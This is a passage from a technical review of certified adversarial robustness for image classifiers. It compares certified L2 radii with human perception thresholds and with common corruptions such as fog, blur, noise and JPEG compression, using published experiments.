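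The limit applies to smoothing, not to certification in general. In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) built networks in which each unit computes the largest difference between its inputs and a set of stored numbers. If no input value moves by more than ε, no output moves by more than ε, so the predicted class cannot change when the top score leads by more than 2ε. Their network certifies 40.06% of CIFAR-10 pictures at ε = 8/255. The equivalent L2 radius is 1.74, at which Salman and colleagues' smoothed classifiers certify 24% to 29%.

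At a fixed σ, the certified L2 radius does not shrink as images grow, although a given radius allows less change per value. The formula for the radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), does not contain d. Some papers nevertheless say that smoothing suffers from high dimension in the L2 norm too. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which describes a different method from that of Sun and colleagues, cites an upper bound on the L2 radius that contains the factor 5/√d. But the bound also contains the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise, and for Gaussian noise this radius grows like σ√d. The two factors cancel, leaving an upper bound of about 5σ at any image size.

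### Whether higher resolution helps

Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise, in response to the objection that a fixed L2 radius means less on a large image. They show a hummingbird at 56 by 56 and 224 by 224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5, and the bird is easy to recognize only in the larger version.

When an image is enlarged k times in width and height, the permitted noise, the certified radius and the norm of a change with the same appearance all grow by a factor of k. A radius of 3 at 224 by 224 therefore corresponds to a radius of 6 at 448 by 448. The larger radius allows twelve pixels to turn from black to white instead of three, but each pixel has a quarter of the area. If the change is spread evenly over the image, both radii allow two gray levels per value.

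Blum and colleagues tested this scaling on CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels on a side. They raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and the L2 radius used in training from 0.435 to 0.6525 and 0.87. After conversion to L∞, the three curves of certified accuracy were similar, so the protection per pixel value stayed about the same.

However, enlarged pictures contain no new detail, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with photographs taken at a higher resolution. Real detail might help a base classifier recognize objects under more than k times the noise, and the radius would then grow faster than the norm of a change with the same appearance. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues guarantees only a factor of k, because the classifier in their proof averages away the extra detail.

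The same calculation applies when a system shrinks a camera image before classifying it, for example from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging blocks of ten by ten. Averaging divides the norm of any change by at least ten, so a certified radius of 3 on the small image covers every change of norm below 30 on the original. Spread evenly, a norm of 30 still amounts to two gray levels per value. Radii for different image sizes are therefore best compared after dividing each by the square root of the number of values in the image.

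### Equal norms, different pictures

Converting a radius into gray levels shows how much pixel values can change, but not how the change looks. A change with an L2 norm of about 3 and a PSNR of about 42 dB could brighten a whole photograph by two gray levels, add a random pattern of plus and minus two levels, or put three white dots in a night sky. Whether a person would notice any of these changes depends on the picture, the screen and the viewing distance, and only experiments with observers can establish that.

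## Experiments with human observers

People may notice that a photograph has been altered, and a larger alteration may lead them to name a different object. Comparing a certified radius with the noticing threshold shows whether it covers the attacks that nobody would see. The naming threshold limits how large the radius should be, because a classifier should change its answer once an image of a dog has been altered into an image of a frog.

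### When people notice an attack

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) measured how often people notice ordinary attacks. Paid participants, recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and another image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. The photographs came from 100 ImageNet classes, and the attacks targeted ResNet-50 networks trained to resist them. These networks usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels.

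Participants called identical pairs "different" 4.1% of the time. They gave that answer for 8% of the attacked pairs at an L2 norm of 2.35, 12% at 4.71 and 51% at 9.41. (Laidlaw and colleagues list these bounds as 600, 1,200 and 2,400, on a scale from 0 to 255.) Allowing for the 4.1% false-alarm rate, people noticed about 4%, 8% and 49% of the attacks.

These rates support the remark by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues that certified radii are typically smaller than imperceptible changes, at least for attacks of this kind. The best median radius on ImageNet is now about 1, less than half the smallest norm in the experiment. But an L2 ball also contains many changes that look very different from a typical attack.

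### Equal norms, unequal visibility

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, compared adversarial attacks with simpler image changes. Participants saw a 299 by 299 pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step. They submitted the image once it looked just noticeably different, and could go back to the original as often as they liked. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks.

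Two of the ten changes came from standard attacks. The other eight moved a chosen set of values toward the middle of the brightness range, raising dark values and lowering bright ones by the same number of gray levels. The table shows the study's median thresholds, with norms converted to the unit pixel scale. The last column shows each norm multiplied by 224/299, which is the norm of a change that looks the same on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

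| Change | Photograph | Gray levels per changed value | L2 norm at 299 pixels | Equivalent at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 scattered pixels, all channels | Panda | 31 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels | Cat | 35 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 288 red values around the eyes | Cat | 37 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 288 scattered red values | Cat | 62 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Square of 101 by 101 pixels | Panda | 6 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
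| Attack with many small steps | Macaw | about 2 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Square of 101 by 101 pixels | Cat | 12 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Every value in the image | Macaw | 8.5 | 17.3 | 12.9 |
| Every value in the image | Panda | 9.5 | 19.3 | 14.5 |

The largest threshold in the table is more than nine times the smallest. A ball of radius 3 on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph therefore includes changes that most participants could see, such as the scattered pixels, the small rectangle and the altered eyes, but excludes changes that most could not see, such as a shift of every value toward mid-gray with a norm of 10.

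Smaller balls contain fewer visible changes. Sen and colleagues also let participants change the red value of a single pixel by up to 128 gray levels, which has a norm of 0.5, and many gave up without seeing any difference. All the medians in the table correspond to norms of at least 1.5. But the study used only three photographs and a few patterns, so 1.5 is not a safe lower limit for visible changes in all images. A white dot in a night sky, for example, might well be visible at a norm of 1.

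No other pixel norm would solve the problem, because pixel norms do not depend on where a change falls. The two changes to the cat's red channel each affect 288 values, so at the same number of gray levels, every pixel norm gives both changes the same size. Participants noticed the change at 37 gray levels around the eyes but only at 62 when the values were scattered, probably because participants were looking at the eyes.

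Sen and colleagues looked for the measure that varied least across all the just-noticeably altered versions of a photograph. The 3-norm did best, though it still varied considerably between patterns. It adds up the cubes of the changes instead of their squares, then takes the cube root. Cubing gives more weight to large changes in a few pixels, which people noticed at lower L2 norms than faint changes to the whole picture.

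### The most and least visible directions

Sen and colleagues chose their patterns by hand. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) showed in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* that a model of vision can instead predict which patterns people will find easiest and hardest to see.

Suppose a model turns an image x into a list of responses f(x), with the same amount of random noise in each. A small change to the image can be written as αu, where α is its L2 norm and u is a unit vector giving its direction. This change shifts the responses by about αJu, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. Larger shifts are easier to detect against the noise.

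The directions with the largest and smallest shifts are eigenvectors of the matrix JᵀJ, which Berardino and colleagues call eigen-distortions. The predicted threshold in each direction is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 times the smallest, the least visible pattern needs ten times the norm of the most visible one to be seen. If the L2 norm described human vision correctly, all the eigenvalues would be equal and every pattern would have the same threshold.

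To test the predictions, the researchers showed observers a photograph and a distorted copy, one after the other, and asked which looked more distorted. They varied the distortion's norm over 120 trials for each pattern and defined the threshold as the norm at which an observer answered correctly 75% of the time. Because observers had to choose one of the images, their caution about reporting a difference affected the results less than if they had been asked whether the images differed. Ten observers judged patterns derived from VGG16, a network trained to recognize objects, and 19 judged patterns from models trained on people's ratings of distorted images. Each group saw six photographs.

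The best predictions came from simple models of the early visual system that adjust their responses according to local brightness or contrast. The most complete one has only 12 parameters, but the patterns it predicted to be most and least visible matched human sensitivity better than those predicted by a trained network with 436,908 parameters. In these models, a change produces a weaker response where the image already has strong contrast than it does on a smooth patch. *Learning to Observe* (2019) points out that people also notice noise much more easily on a plain background than on a textured one, so the same change may be visible in a clear sky and invisible in grass.

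### Where the L2 norm works well

In one experiment the L2 norm agreed closely with human judgments. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) applied six attacks at five strengths each to 12 ImageNet photographs, producing 360 altered images. Eighteen observers saw each altered image beside its original, in a laboratory with controlled lighting and a fixed viewing distance, and rated the damage from "imperceptible" to "very annoying".

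In Fezza and colleagues' experiment, the L2 norm had a correlation of 0.914 with observers' average ratings, compared with only 0.517 for the L∞ norm. The L2 norm's rank correlation, which measures how well it ordered the images, was 0.958. Only one of the 15 specialized measures they tested, Most Apparent Distortion, had a higher rank correlation, at 0.973. Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible an attack is, but their results support this for the L∞ norm and not for the L2 norm.

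These results are compatible with those of Sen and colleagues because the two studies varied different things. All six attacks follow the network's gradient, and the changes they made ranged from invisible to obvious, so most of the variation in the ratings probably came from the strength of the attack. The L2 norm measures strength well when the kind of change stays the same, but it fails for comparing an attack with a patch or a loss of contrast. A certificate has to cover all of these changes at once.

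### Distances computed from network activations

Perceptual distances are meant to work across different kinds of change. The one most common in research on attacks is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which compares how a neural network responds to two images. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run both images through the same network and record the activations, the numbers that its internal units produce, at several layers.
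2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of activations to an L2 norm of 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join all the values for each image into one long list and take the L2 distance between the two lists.

LPIPS is therefore still an L2 distance, but between network activations instead of pixel values.

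Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS distances with their participants' answers for seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The attacks included small spatial distortions, changes of color and changes to the data in a compressed image file. When LPIPS used AlexNet, the average LPIPS distance of an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. The pixel L2 norm matched people's answers less well than LPIPS computed from an untrained network.

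The 0.94 describes averages over many images, and attacks with the same LPIPS limit were not always equally visible. At a limit of 0.5, people called 27% of the pairs from one attack different, but only 9% of the pairs from another. The second attack stayed below the limit, which may explain some of the gap.

A model can also correlate well with human ratings and still fail seriously. Berardino and colleagues trained three models on the same human ratings and got correlations of 0.82 to 0.86 on new images, with the two large networks slightly ahead of the small model of early vision. The small model did better than both networks when observers judged the patterns that each model predicted to be most and least visible. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) also reports that models that fit the ratings equally well can differ strongly in which distortions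 they predict people will notice. An attacker searches for such extreme cases, so a certificate stated in LPIPS would need more support than a good correlation on typical attacks.

The choice of layers matters too. Sen and colleagues measured distances in the last hidden layer of a recognition network and found a worse fit than with pixel norms. For the macaw, the median distance at the noticing threshold was 13.6 for an attack and 1.8 for scattered red dots, as expected, since the attack aimed to change that network's output and the dots did not. Berardino and colleagues found that the early layers of VGG16 predicted human sensitivity better than the deeper ones. This may partly explain why LPIPS, which includes early layers, does better.

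### How viewing conditions affect the threshold

The two online studies of noticing found different thresholds for ordinary attacks. In one, the median threshold for the attack on the macaw was 3.1, converted to 224 by 224 pixels. In the other, by Laidlaw and colleagues, people did not call half the pairs different until the norm reached 9.41, and at 4.71 only 12% of the answers were "different".

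The viewing method probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Participants in the study by Sen and colleagues had unlimited time and could flip back and forth between versions, so a faint pattern would seem to flicker. Participants in the other study saw each image for one second, and a blank screen between images hid any flicker. The studies also used different attacks and asked participants different questions. Some people report a difference only when they are sure, which raises the measured threshold even if their eyesight is no worse than other people's.

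Brief online tests measure how often people miss a change under one set of conditions, on screens whose brightness and size the researchers did not control, so they can't establish that the change is invisible. A person with a good monitor, both files and plenty of time might find changes that nearly everyone missed in a one-second comparison. The averages can also hide differences between photographs. Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgments on 2,800 pairs, or five per pair, which is too few to establish a threshold for any single image. The 8% at norm 2.35 could come from small effects on every photograph or from obvious ones on a few with plain backgrounds.

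The observers in all these experiments had an original for comparison, which made changes easier to notice than they would be in practice. A content moderator or a driver usually sees only the altered image, a limit that Sen and colleagues acknowledge. Without an original, a person can only notice that a picture looks odd, and a slight loss of contrast may not look odd at any norm mentioned here.

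### When people name a different object

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked people to classify altered images without showing them the originals. In the L2 part of the study, 99 participants sorted small CIFAR-10 images into the dataset's ten classes. One group saw unaltered images and classified 93% correctly. Two other groups saw images that fooled a robust network and differed from the originals by an L2 distance of exactly 6.

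The changes in the two altered sets had the same norm and differed only in how the attack began. When Sharif and colleagues started the attack from a version that kept the local structure of the original, people still named 89% of the pictures correctly, almost as many as without the changes. When the attack started from a version that disturbed the structure as much as possible, accuracy fell to 57%.

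A change with a norm of 6 on a CIFAR-10 picture is about 28 gray levels per color value. The same change per value on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has a norm of 42, at least 14 times the usual certified radii on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 results therefore do not show that those radii include changes that mislead people.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) gives a more direct comparison. The study used full-size photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and measured norms on the unit pixel scale. The researchers recruited 119 people through Mechanical Turk. Each trial showed one photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen and nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They used trials with simple shapes to estimate how often each participant answered at random, and corrected for it.

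The altered photographs came from attacks on one of four versions of ResNet-50. One version had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it, with changes of norm up to 1, 3 or 10. Attacks on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at a norm of 30. At the same norm, attacks on the network trained at norm 3 changed about 90% of people's answers.

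Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people's answers stay stable under random changes up to a norm of 30, so the size of the change does not explain the effect. That estimate is conservative, since the hummingbird in Cohen and colleagues' paper is still easy to recognize under noise of norm 194. Robust training seems to make a network rely more on features that people also use, such as head shape or fur texture. An attack on such a network has to alter those features, and people then see a different animal.

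The match with human vision is incomplete. Changing people's answers took a perturbation with about twice the norm needed to change those of a second, separately trained network of the same kind. Lengthening the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result does not depend on a very short glimpse.

The researchers could also shift people's answers toward a chosen class. At a norm of 30, participants picked the intended animal in 60% of cases, compared with about 11% for guessing. Changes designed with the robust network needed a norm of about 9 to move more than 10% of answers to the intended class. The method also succeeded 55% of the time on arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time on images of pure noise.

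These figures are limited evidence about deception because participants had to choose one of nine animals and could not report that an animal looked wrong or that they saw two at once. A norm of 30 is about 20 gray levels per value, so many of the altered photographs probably looked strange. The experiment shows what people take the main object to be after a brief look, but not whether they would accept the picture as genuine if they could study it.

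### How far apart natural images are

Gaziv and colleagues found a typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, where the maximum possible is 388. A change of norm 30 is less than a quarter of the distance to another photograph, and a radius of 3 is about 2% of it. Blending one photograph with another of the intended class had no measurable effect on people's answers up to norm 30, and passed the 10% mark only at norm 47. The direction found with the robust network is thus about five times as efficient as a straight line toward a real example.

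Harmless changes can produce much larger L2 distances. Sharif and colleagues show a dog and a horse from CIFAR-10 that still look much like the originals after a slight rotation or shift, yet the L2 distance is at least 15.83 in each case. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the same change per value would give an L2 distance of about 111, nearly the distance between two unrelated photographs.

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, used a robust network to make animals in photographs easier to recognize. People choosing among 16 animal classes became more accurate as the L2 norm of the change grew, and the paper's examples include norms of 10 and 20. Three standard image enhancement methods, which adjust properties such as lighting and contrast, changed the photographs by average L2 distances of 26, 43 and 106 without raising accuracy. Routine photo editing can therefore go far outside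 any published certified radius and leave people about as able to name the object.

### When a certified radius is too large

If a certified ball contains an image that people would put in another class, the certificate guarantees that the classifier gets that image wrong. Benchmarks still count a larger radius as better, because they compare the classifier's prediction only with the label of the original image.

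The distance between real images of different classes limits the certified radius. If two images have different true classes and lie a distance D apart, a classifier that labels both correctly cannot have certified radii around them that add up to more than D. Otherwise, some image between them would lie in both certified balls, and the classifier would have to give it both labels.

Handwritten digits of different classes can be so close together that they can't all have large certified radii. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) shows a 7 and a 9 with an L2 distance of only 3.21. If a classifier gets both right, at least one of them has a certified radius of no more than about 1.6. Goodfellow also shows a digit that is closer to a digit of another class than to a noisy copy of itself, which a reader would still recognize as the same digit. No L2 radius around the original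 can include the noisy copy without also including the other digit.

People can produce such label changes deliberately. In another part of the study by Sharif and colleagues, a team member edited 75 digits by hand to mislead both people and a network. The edits changed about 4.5% of the pixels on average, or 35 of 784. Even if all 35 went from black to white, the L2 norm would be about 5.9. Participants gave the original label 3% of the time, and they were confident in their answers.

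ImageNet seems to leave more room for larger certificates. The usual radii go up to 3, while the changes designed by Gaziv and colleagues needed a norm of about 9 to steer even a tenth of people's answers to a chosen animal. This comparison may overstate the room, because making people see any other animal is easier than making them see a particular one. A certificate at a norm of 30 would clearly be too strong, because it would require the classifier to answer "dog" for altered photographs that most people no longer call a dog.

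Nine broad animal groups are also much easier to tell apart than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Talbot and colleagues taught people to distinguish four kinds of moth, using photographs in which a robust network had exaggerated the relevant features through changes with a norm of up to 8. In one class, the change visibly enlarged the spots on the wings. A change of similar size might erase such spots. For classes that differ only in details like these, the largest sensible radius may be well below what the experiments with dogs and frogs suggest.

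## Common corruptions: noise, blur, weather and compression

Dim light, weather, lens blur and file compression change photographs without any attacker. The standard test of such common corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used software to simulate 15 kinds of damage to the photographs in ImageNet's usual test set, each at five severities. Three are types of noise: Gaussian noise, which can appear in dim light; shot noise, which occurs because light arrives in discrete photons; and impulse noise, which turns scattered values fully dark or fully bright. Four are types of blur, caused by poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion and zooming. The others are snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

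Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the benchmark measures how well a classifier performs on corruptions that weren't in its training data. A smoothed classifier can't fully meet this condition, because its base classifier has to be trained on Gaussian noise. Its results on blur and weather are therefore more informative than its results on noise.

### How large the corruptions are

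The table gives L2 norms for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. The settings come from YAMLE, a machine-learning software package that adapts the original ImageNet-C code. *ConwayNet* (2026) lists the same settings for the three noise types.

| Corruption | Mildest setting | L2 norm | Strongest setting | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation 0.08 | 31 | standard deviation 0.38 | 147 |
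| Shot noise | 60 photons at white | 34 | 3 photons at white | 150 |
| Impulse noise | 3% of values replaced | 34 to 48 | 27% of values replaced | 101 to 143 |
| Brightness | raised by 0.1 | up to 39 | raised by 0.5 | up to 194 |
| Contrast | 40% kept | 52 | 5% kept | 83 |
| Fog | 60% fog | at least 52 | 75% fog | at least 65 |

The figures for Gaussian and shot noise do not account for the clipping of pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, so those for the strongest noise are somewhat too high. The shot noise figures are also based on an assumed average pixel value of 0.45, and the contrast and fog figures on an assumed standard deviation of 0.225 for the pixel values within a photograph. Both values are typical of ImageNet.

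Even the mildest Gaussian noise has a norm about ten times the largest usual certified radius. A brightness shift of 0.1 reaches a norm of 39 only in a gray picture, because in a colored pixel the software raises the brightest channel by 0.1 and the other two by less. Fog blends the photograph with a cloudy gray pattern. At the mildest severity, each value is 40% photograph and 60% pattern, so the scene loses as much contrast as it does at the mildest contrast setting.

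The L2 norm of a blur depends on how much detail the photograph contains. The mildest defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a disk with a radius of three pixels. In a picture whose only detail is a full-height vertical edge between values of 0.25 and 0.75, this blur spreads the edge over six columns and produces a change with a norm of about 8, and most photographs contain many edges.

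The effect of JPEG compression also depends on the picture. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds their strengths, more coarsely at lower quality. ImageNet-C uses quality settings from 25 down to 7, out of 100. A compressed photograph with a PSNR of 30 dB, a plausible value for visible compression, differs from the original by an L2 norm of 12. Staying within a radius of 3 requires a PSNR of 42 dB, so only light compression is likely to stay within that radius.

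Ordinary camera noise can be far smaller than the noise in ImageNet-C. If a white pixel registers N photons, shot noise in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a norm of about 260/√N, so a norm below 3 requires about 7,500 photons. At 5,000 photons, the norm is 3.7. If the picture is made by shrinking one of 2,240 by 2,240 pixels through averaging, each remaining pixel combines 100 originals and the norm drops to 0.37. In light a hundred times dimmer, the norm returns to 3.7. This calculation leaves out the sensor's electronic noise and the camera's processing, but it suggests that sensor noise in good light, like 8-bit rounding, is an everyday change that certificates can cover.

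The L2 norm of a corruption is a poor guide to how much it damages an image. The strongest contrast setting leaves a nearly uniform gray picture, yet the norm of that change is little more than half that of the strongest Gaussian noise. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), the average L2 distance for elastic stretching of CIFAR-10 images falls as the severity rises.

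### Worst-case and average-case robustness

A corruption far outside the certified ball may still leave the answer unchanged. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average,

E[P(f(c(x)) = y)],

which is the probability that the classifier f gives the right class y for an image x after a randomly drawn corruption c. Adversarial robustness is instead a minimum over all changes δ below some size b:

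min P(f(x + δ) = y), over all ‖δ‖ < b.

Randomized smoothing proves a worst-case guarantee from an average-case measurement. In the worked example with σ = 0.5, one vote count shows that the base classifier keeps its answer under at least 99% of random changes with an L2 norm of about 194. The same count also shows that no change with a norm below 1.16 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

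The two norms are so far apart because random noise, unlike an attack, puts little of its norm into any one direction. If a flat boundary lies 1.16 from the image, Gaussian noise at the mildest ImageNet-C setting would cross it only if the noise's component toward the boundary were more than 14 standard deviations above its mean.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this geometry to predict how close the errors of ordinary networks are. If a classifier with a flat boundary makes errors on a share μ of noisy copies, its nearest error lies at a distance of

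d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Because −Φ⁻¹(μ) equals Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), this is the same expression as the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues, which is a guarantee for the smoothed classifier. Ford and colleagues used it to predict the distance to errors of the unsmoothed network, then used attacks to search for them. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found most errors at roughly the predicted distances.

In one example, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 and a norm of about 31. The formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about 1,300 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

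Ford and colleagues also apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for every classifier. If the error rate under noise is μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. At the mildest ImageNet-C noise level, the error rate would have to be below about 4 in 10³⁶ for most copies to lie farther than 1 from any error. No test can measure a rate that low, so high accuracy under mild noise is almost no evidence of a worst-case radius of 1.

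A network can also become more stable under ordinary image changes without gaining much protection against attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defense that other researchers had already broken. On sequences of small images with gradually changing noise, blur, weather and camera position, the defense reduced unwanted changes in the network's answer by 41%.

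The comparison with random noise works less well for fog or brightness, because a uniform brightening puts its whole norm into one direction. Brightening a gray picture by 0.1 moves it by 39 in L2 norm, and if 3% of that movement points toward a flat boundary 1.16 away, the classification changes. Whether that happens depends on what the classifier has learned, so it has to be tested.

### How smoothed classifiers do on corrupted images

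Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. They trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs, smoothed it with σ = 0.5 and certified 350 photographs for each corruption and severity. They report the average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero. Each radius is centered on the corrupted image, as it would be in a deployed system without access to the clean one.

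The average certified radius was 0.600 on unaltered photographs and 0.256 across all corruptions in ImageNet-C, a drop of 57%. The table compares this baseline with two improved training methods. Consistency training trains the base classifier to make similar predictions on different noisy versions of an image. FourierMix, which Sun, Mehra and colleagues propose, adds training images with randomly altered wave patterns.

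| Corruption, averaged over severities | Noise training only | With consistency training | With FourierMix as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.736 | 0.751 |
| JPEG compression | 0.507 | 0.702 | 0.694 |
| Brightness | 0.419 | 0.551 | 0.544 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.342 | 0.537 | 0.515 |
| Motion blur | 0.212 | 0.351 | 0.380 |
| Defocus blur | 0.174 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Snow | 0.148 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
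| Contrast | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.073 |
| Fog | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| All 15 corruptions | 0.256 | 0.395 | 0.399 |

The average certified radius in fog is 0.013, so at most 2.6% of the foggy photographs can have both a correct answer and a certified radius of 0.5 or more. A larger share would by itself push the average above 0.013. The same calculation gives at most 5.4% for low contrast. Better training helps with most corruptions, but even the best average for fog, 0.041, allows at most 8.2% at radius 0.5. Nearly all of the overall gain comes from consistency training rather than FourierMix.

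Noise does less harm because it resembles the noise that smoothing already adds. The standard deviations of independent noise combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so an image with corruption noise of 0.08 and smoothing noise of 0.5 has total noise of 0.506. At the strongest corruption setting, the total is 0.63, about a quarter more than the noise used to train the base classifier.

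Sun, Mehra and colleagues explain the overall pattern by spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness varies across a picture. The average radius was 0.385 for noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, which mostly affect fine detail (high frequencies). It was 0.228 for blur and elastic stretching, which they class as middle-frequency, and 0.155 for weather and contrast, which mainly affect broad areas. Natural photographs contain very little high-frequency content, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Training on noise therefore exposes a network to large relative changes in fine detail but only small ones in broad structure.

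In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, the researchers added a single wave pattern to each picture, always with an L2 norm of 4, and measured the average certified radius for each frequency. The average was below 0.3 at low and middle frequencies for all three training methods tested, but much higher at high frequencies. Since all the patterns had the same norm, their frequency must account for the difference.

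### Why fog and low contrast are so hard

Frequency can't fully explain this, because brightness also affects broad areas but leaves a larger certified radius than Gaussian noise. Fog and the contrast setting also both shrink the differences between light and dark, while the smoothing noise stays the same.

Suppose a corruption keeps a share k of the contrast around an average value m. A noisy copy of the corrupted image is then

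m + k(x − m) + noise = m + k(x − m + noise/k).

Multiplying a photograph's contrast by k and then adding noise of standard deviation σ gives a low-contrast version of the original photograph with noise of σ/k. No base classifier can recover more from this image than from the original with noise of σ/k. At the mildest contrast setting, k is 0.4, so noise of σ = 0.5 obscures as much as noise of 1.25 would in the original. At the strongest setting, k is 0.05, and the same noise is equivalent to noise of 10.

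Even a base classifier that restored the contrast perfectly would lose certified radius. A change of norm r in the low-contrast image becomes one of norm r/k once the contrast is restored. The certified radius is therefore k times the radius the same classifier could certify on the original photograph with noise of σ/k. Real fog also reduces contrast, so this limit applies beyond the benchmark. Using less smoothing noise would help but would also lower the maximum certified radius.

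The same effect weakens an argument by Sun, Mehra and colleagues. They conclude that the low-frequency corruptions in CIFAR-10 are not simply too difficult, because other networks, trained without certificates, keep high accuracy on them. But those networks classify the foggy picture without added noise, and noise of a fixed strength can make an easy picture very hard to classify.

Training on noise by itself also lowers accuracy on some corruptions. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary Inception v3, a standard image network, with one trained on Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.4. They ran both without smoothing and averaged accuracy over the five severities. Noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% and on JPEG compression from 56.2% to 63.6%, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at low contrast. A smoothed classifier has this weakness,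 and fog and low contrast also reduce the image's contrast relative to the noise the classifier adds.

The average radius fell less on CIFAR-10, by 21% (from 0.461 to 0.363). This result is not directly comparable with the ImageNet one, because both the smoothing noise (σ = 0.25) and the corruptions were weaker. For example, the mildest contrast setting keeps 75% of the contrast on CIFAR-10, compared with 40% on ImageNet.

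### Newer classifiers with diffusion denoisers

The tests by Sun, Mehra and colleagues predate smoothing with diffusion models, which has since raised certified accuracy considerably. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report some of the best results in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. The "covariate shift" in the title is the difference between a clean photograph and the denoiser's reconstruction of it, caused by the denoiser misjudging the added noise, and is unrelated to weather or cameras. They search for noise that makes the reconstruction especially misleading, then train the classifier on the results.

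On ImageNet, their certified accuracy is 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0, 40% at 2.0 and 29% at 3.0. These figures are higher than Lei and colleagues' at every radius both groups report. With σ = 0.5, the median certified radius is slightly above 1.5. But the test used only 100 photographs, which gives a standard error of up to five percentage points. A radius of 3 is only a tenth of the norm of ImageNet-C's mildest noise.

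Hedayatnia and colleagues tested their method on the standard versions of three datasets, so their gains on clean photographs do not show how it would perform in fog or blur. A better denoiser may well help there, since it makes the base classifier more accurate at every noise level. But the contrast limit still applies, because it holds for any base classifier, including one with a denoiser in front. At the mildest contrast setting, an image smoothed with σ = 0.5 gives the denoiser no more information than a clear photograph with noise of σ = 1.25. At σ = 1.0, which is slightly less noise, their system correctly classifies 68% of unaltered photographs.

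### What the benchmark leaves out

A benchmark score also depends on how the test images were stored. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues tested the noise-trained Inception network on the strongest Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise in memory but 10% on the published files, though people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. JPEG compression alone does little harm in the table above, so the order of noise and compression matters. Compression changes the fine structure of the noise that the network was trained to handle. In a real camera, compression also comes after sensor noise.

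The software also simplifies reality in other ways. In the YAMLE code, the fog pattern does not depend on distance, so a nearby car fades as much as a building behind it. Defocus blur affects the whole picture equally, although a real lens keeps one distance sharp. The software adds noise independently to each value of a finished photograph, whereas a real camera combines neighboring sensor values, adjusts brightness and often removes noise before saving the file. Frost comes from a few stock pictures. Apart from JPEG storage, each corruption is applied alone, but a photograph taken at night in the rain may have noise, motion blur and water drops at once.

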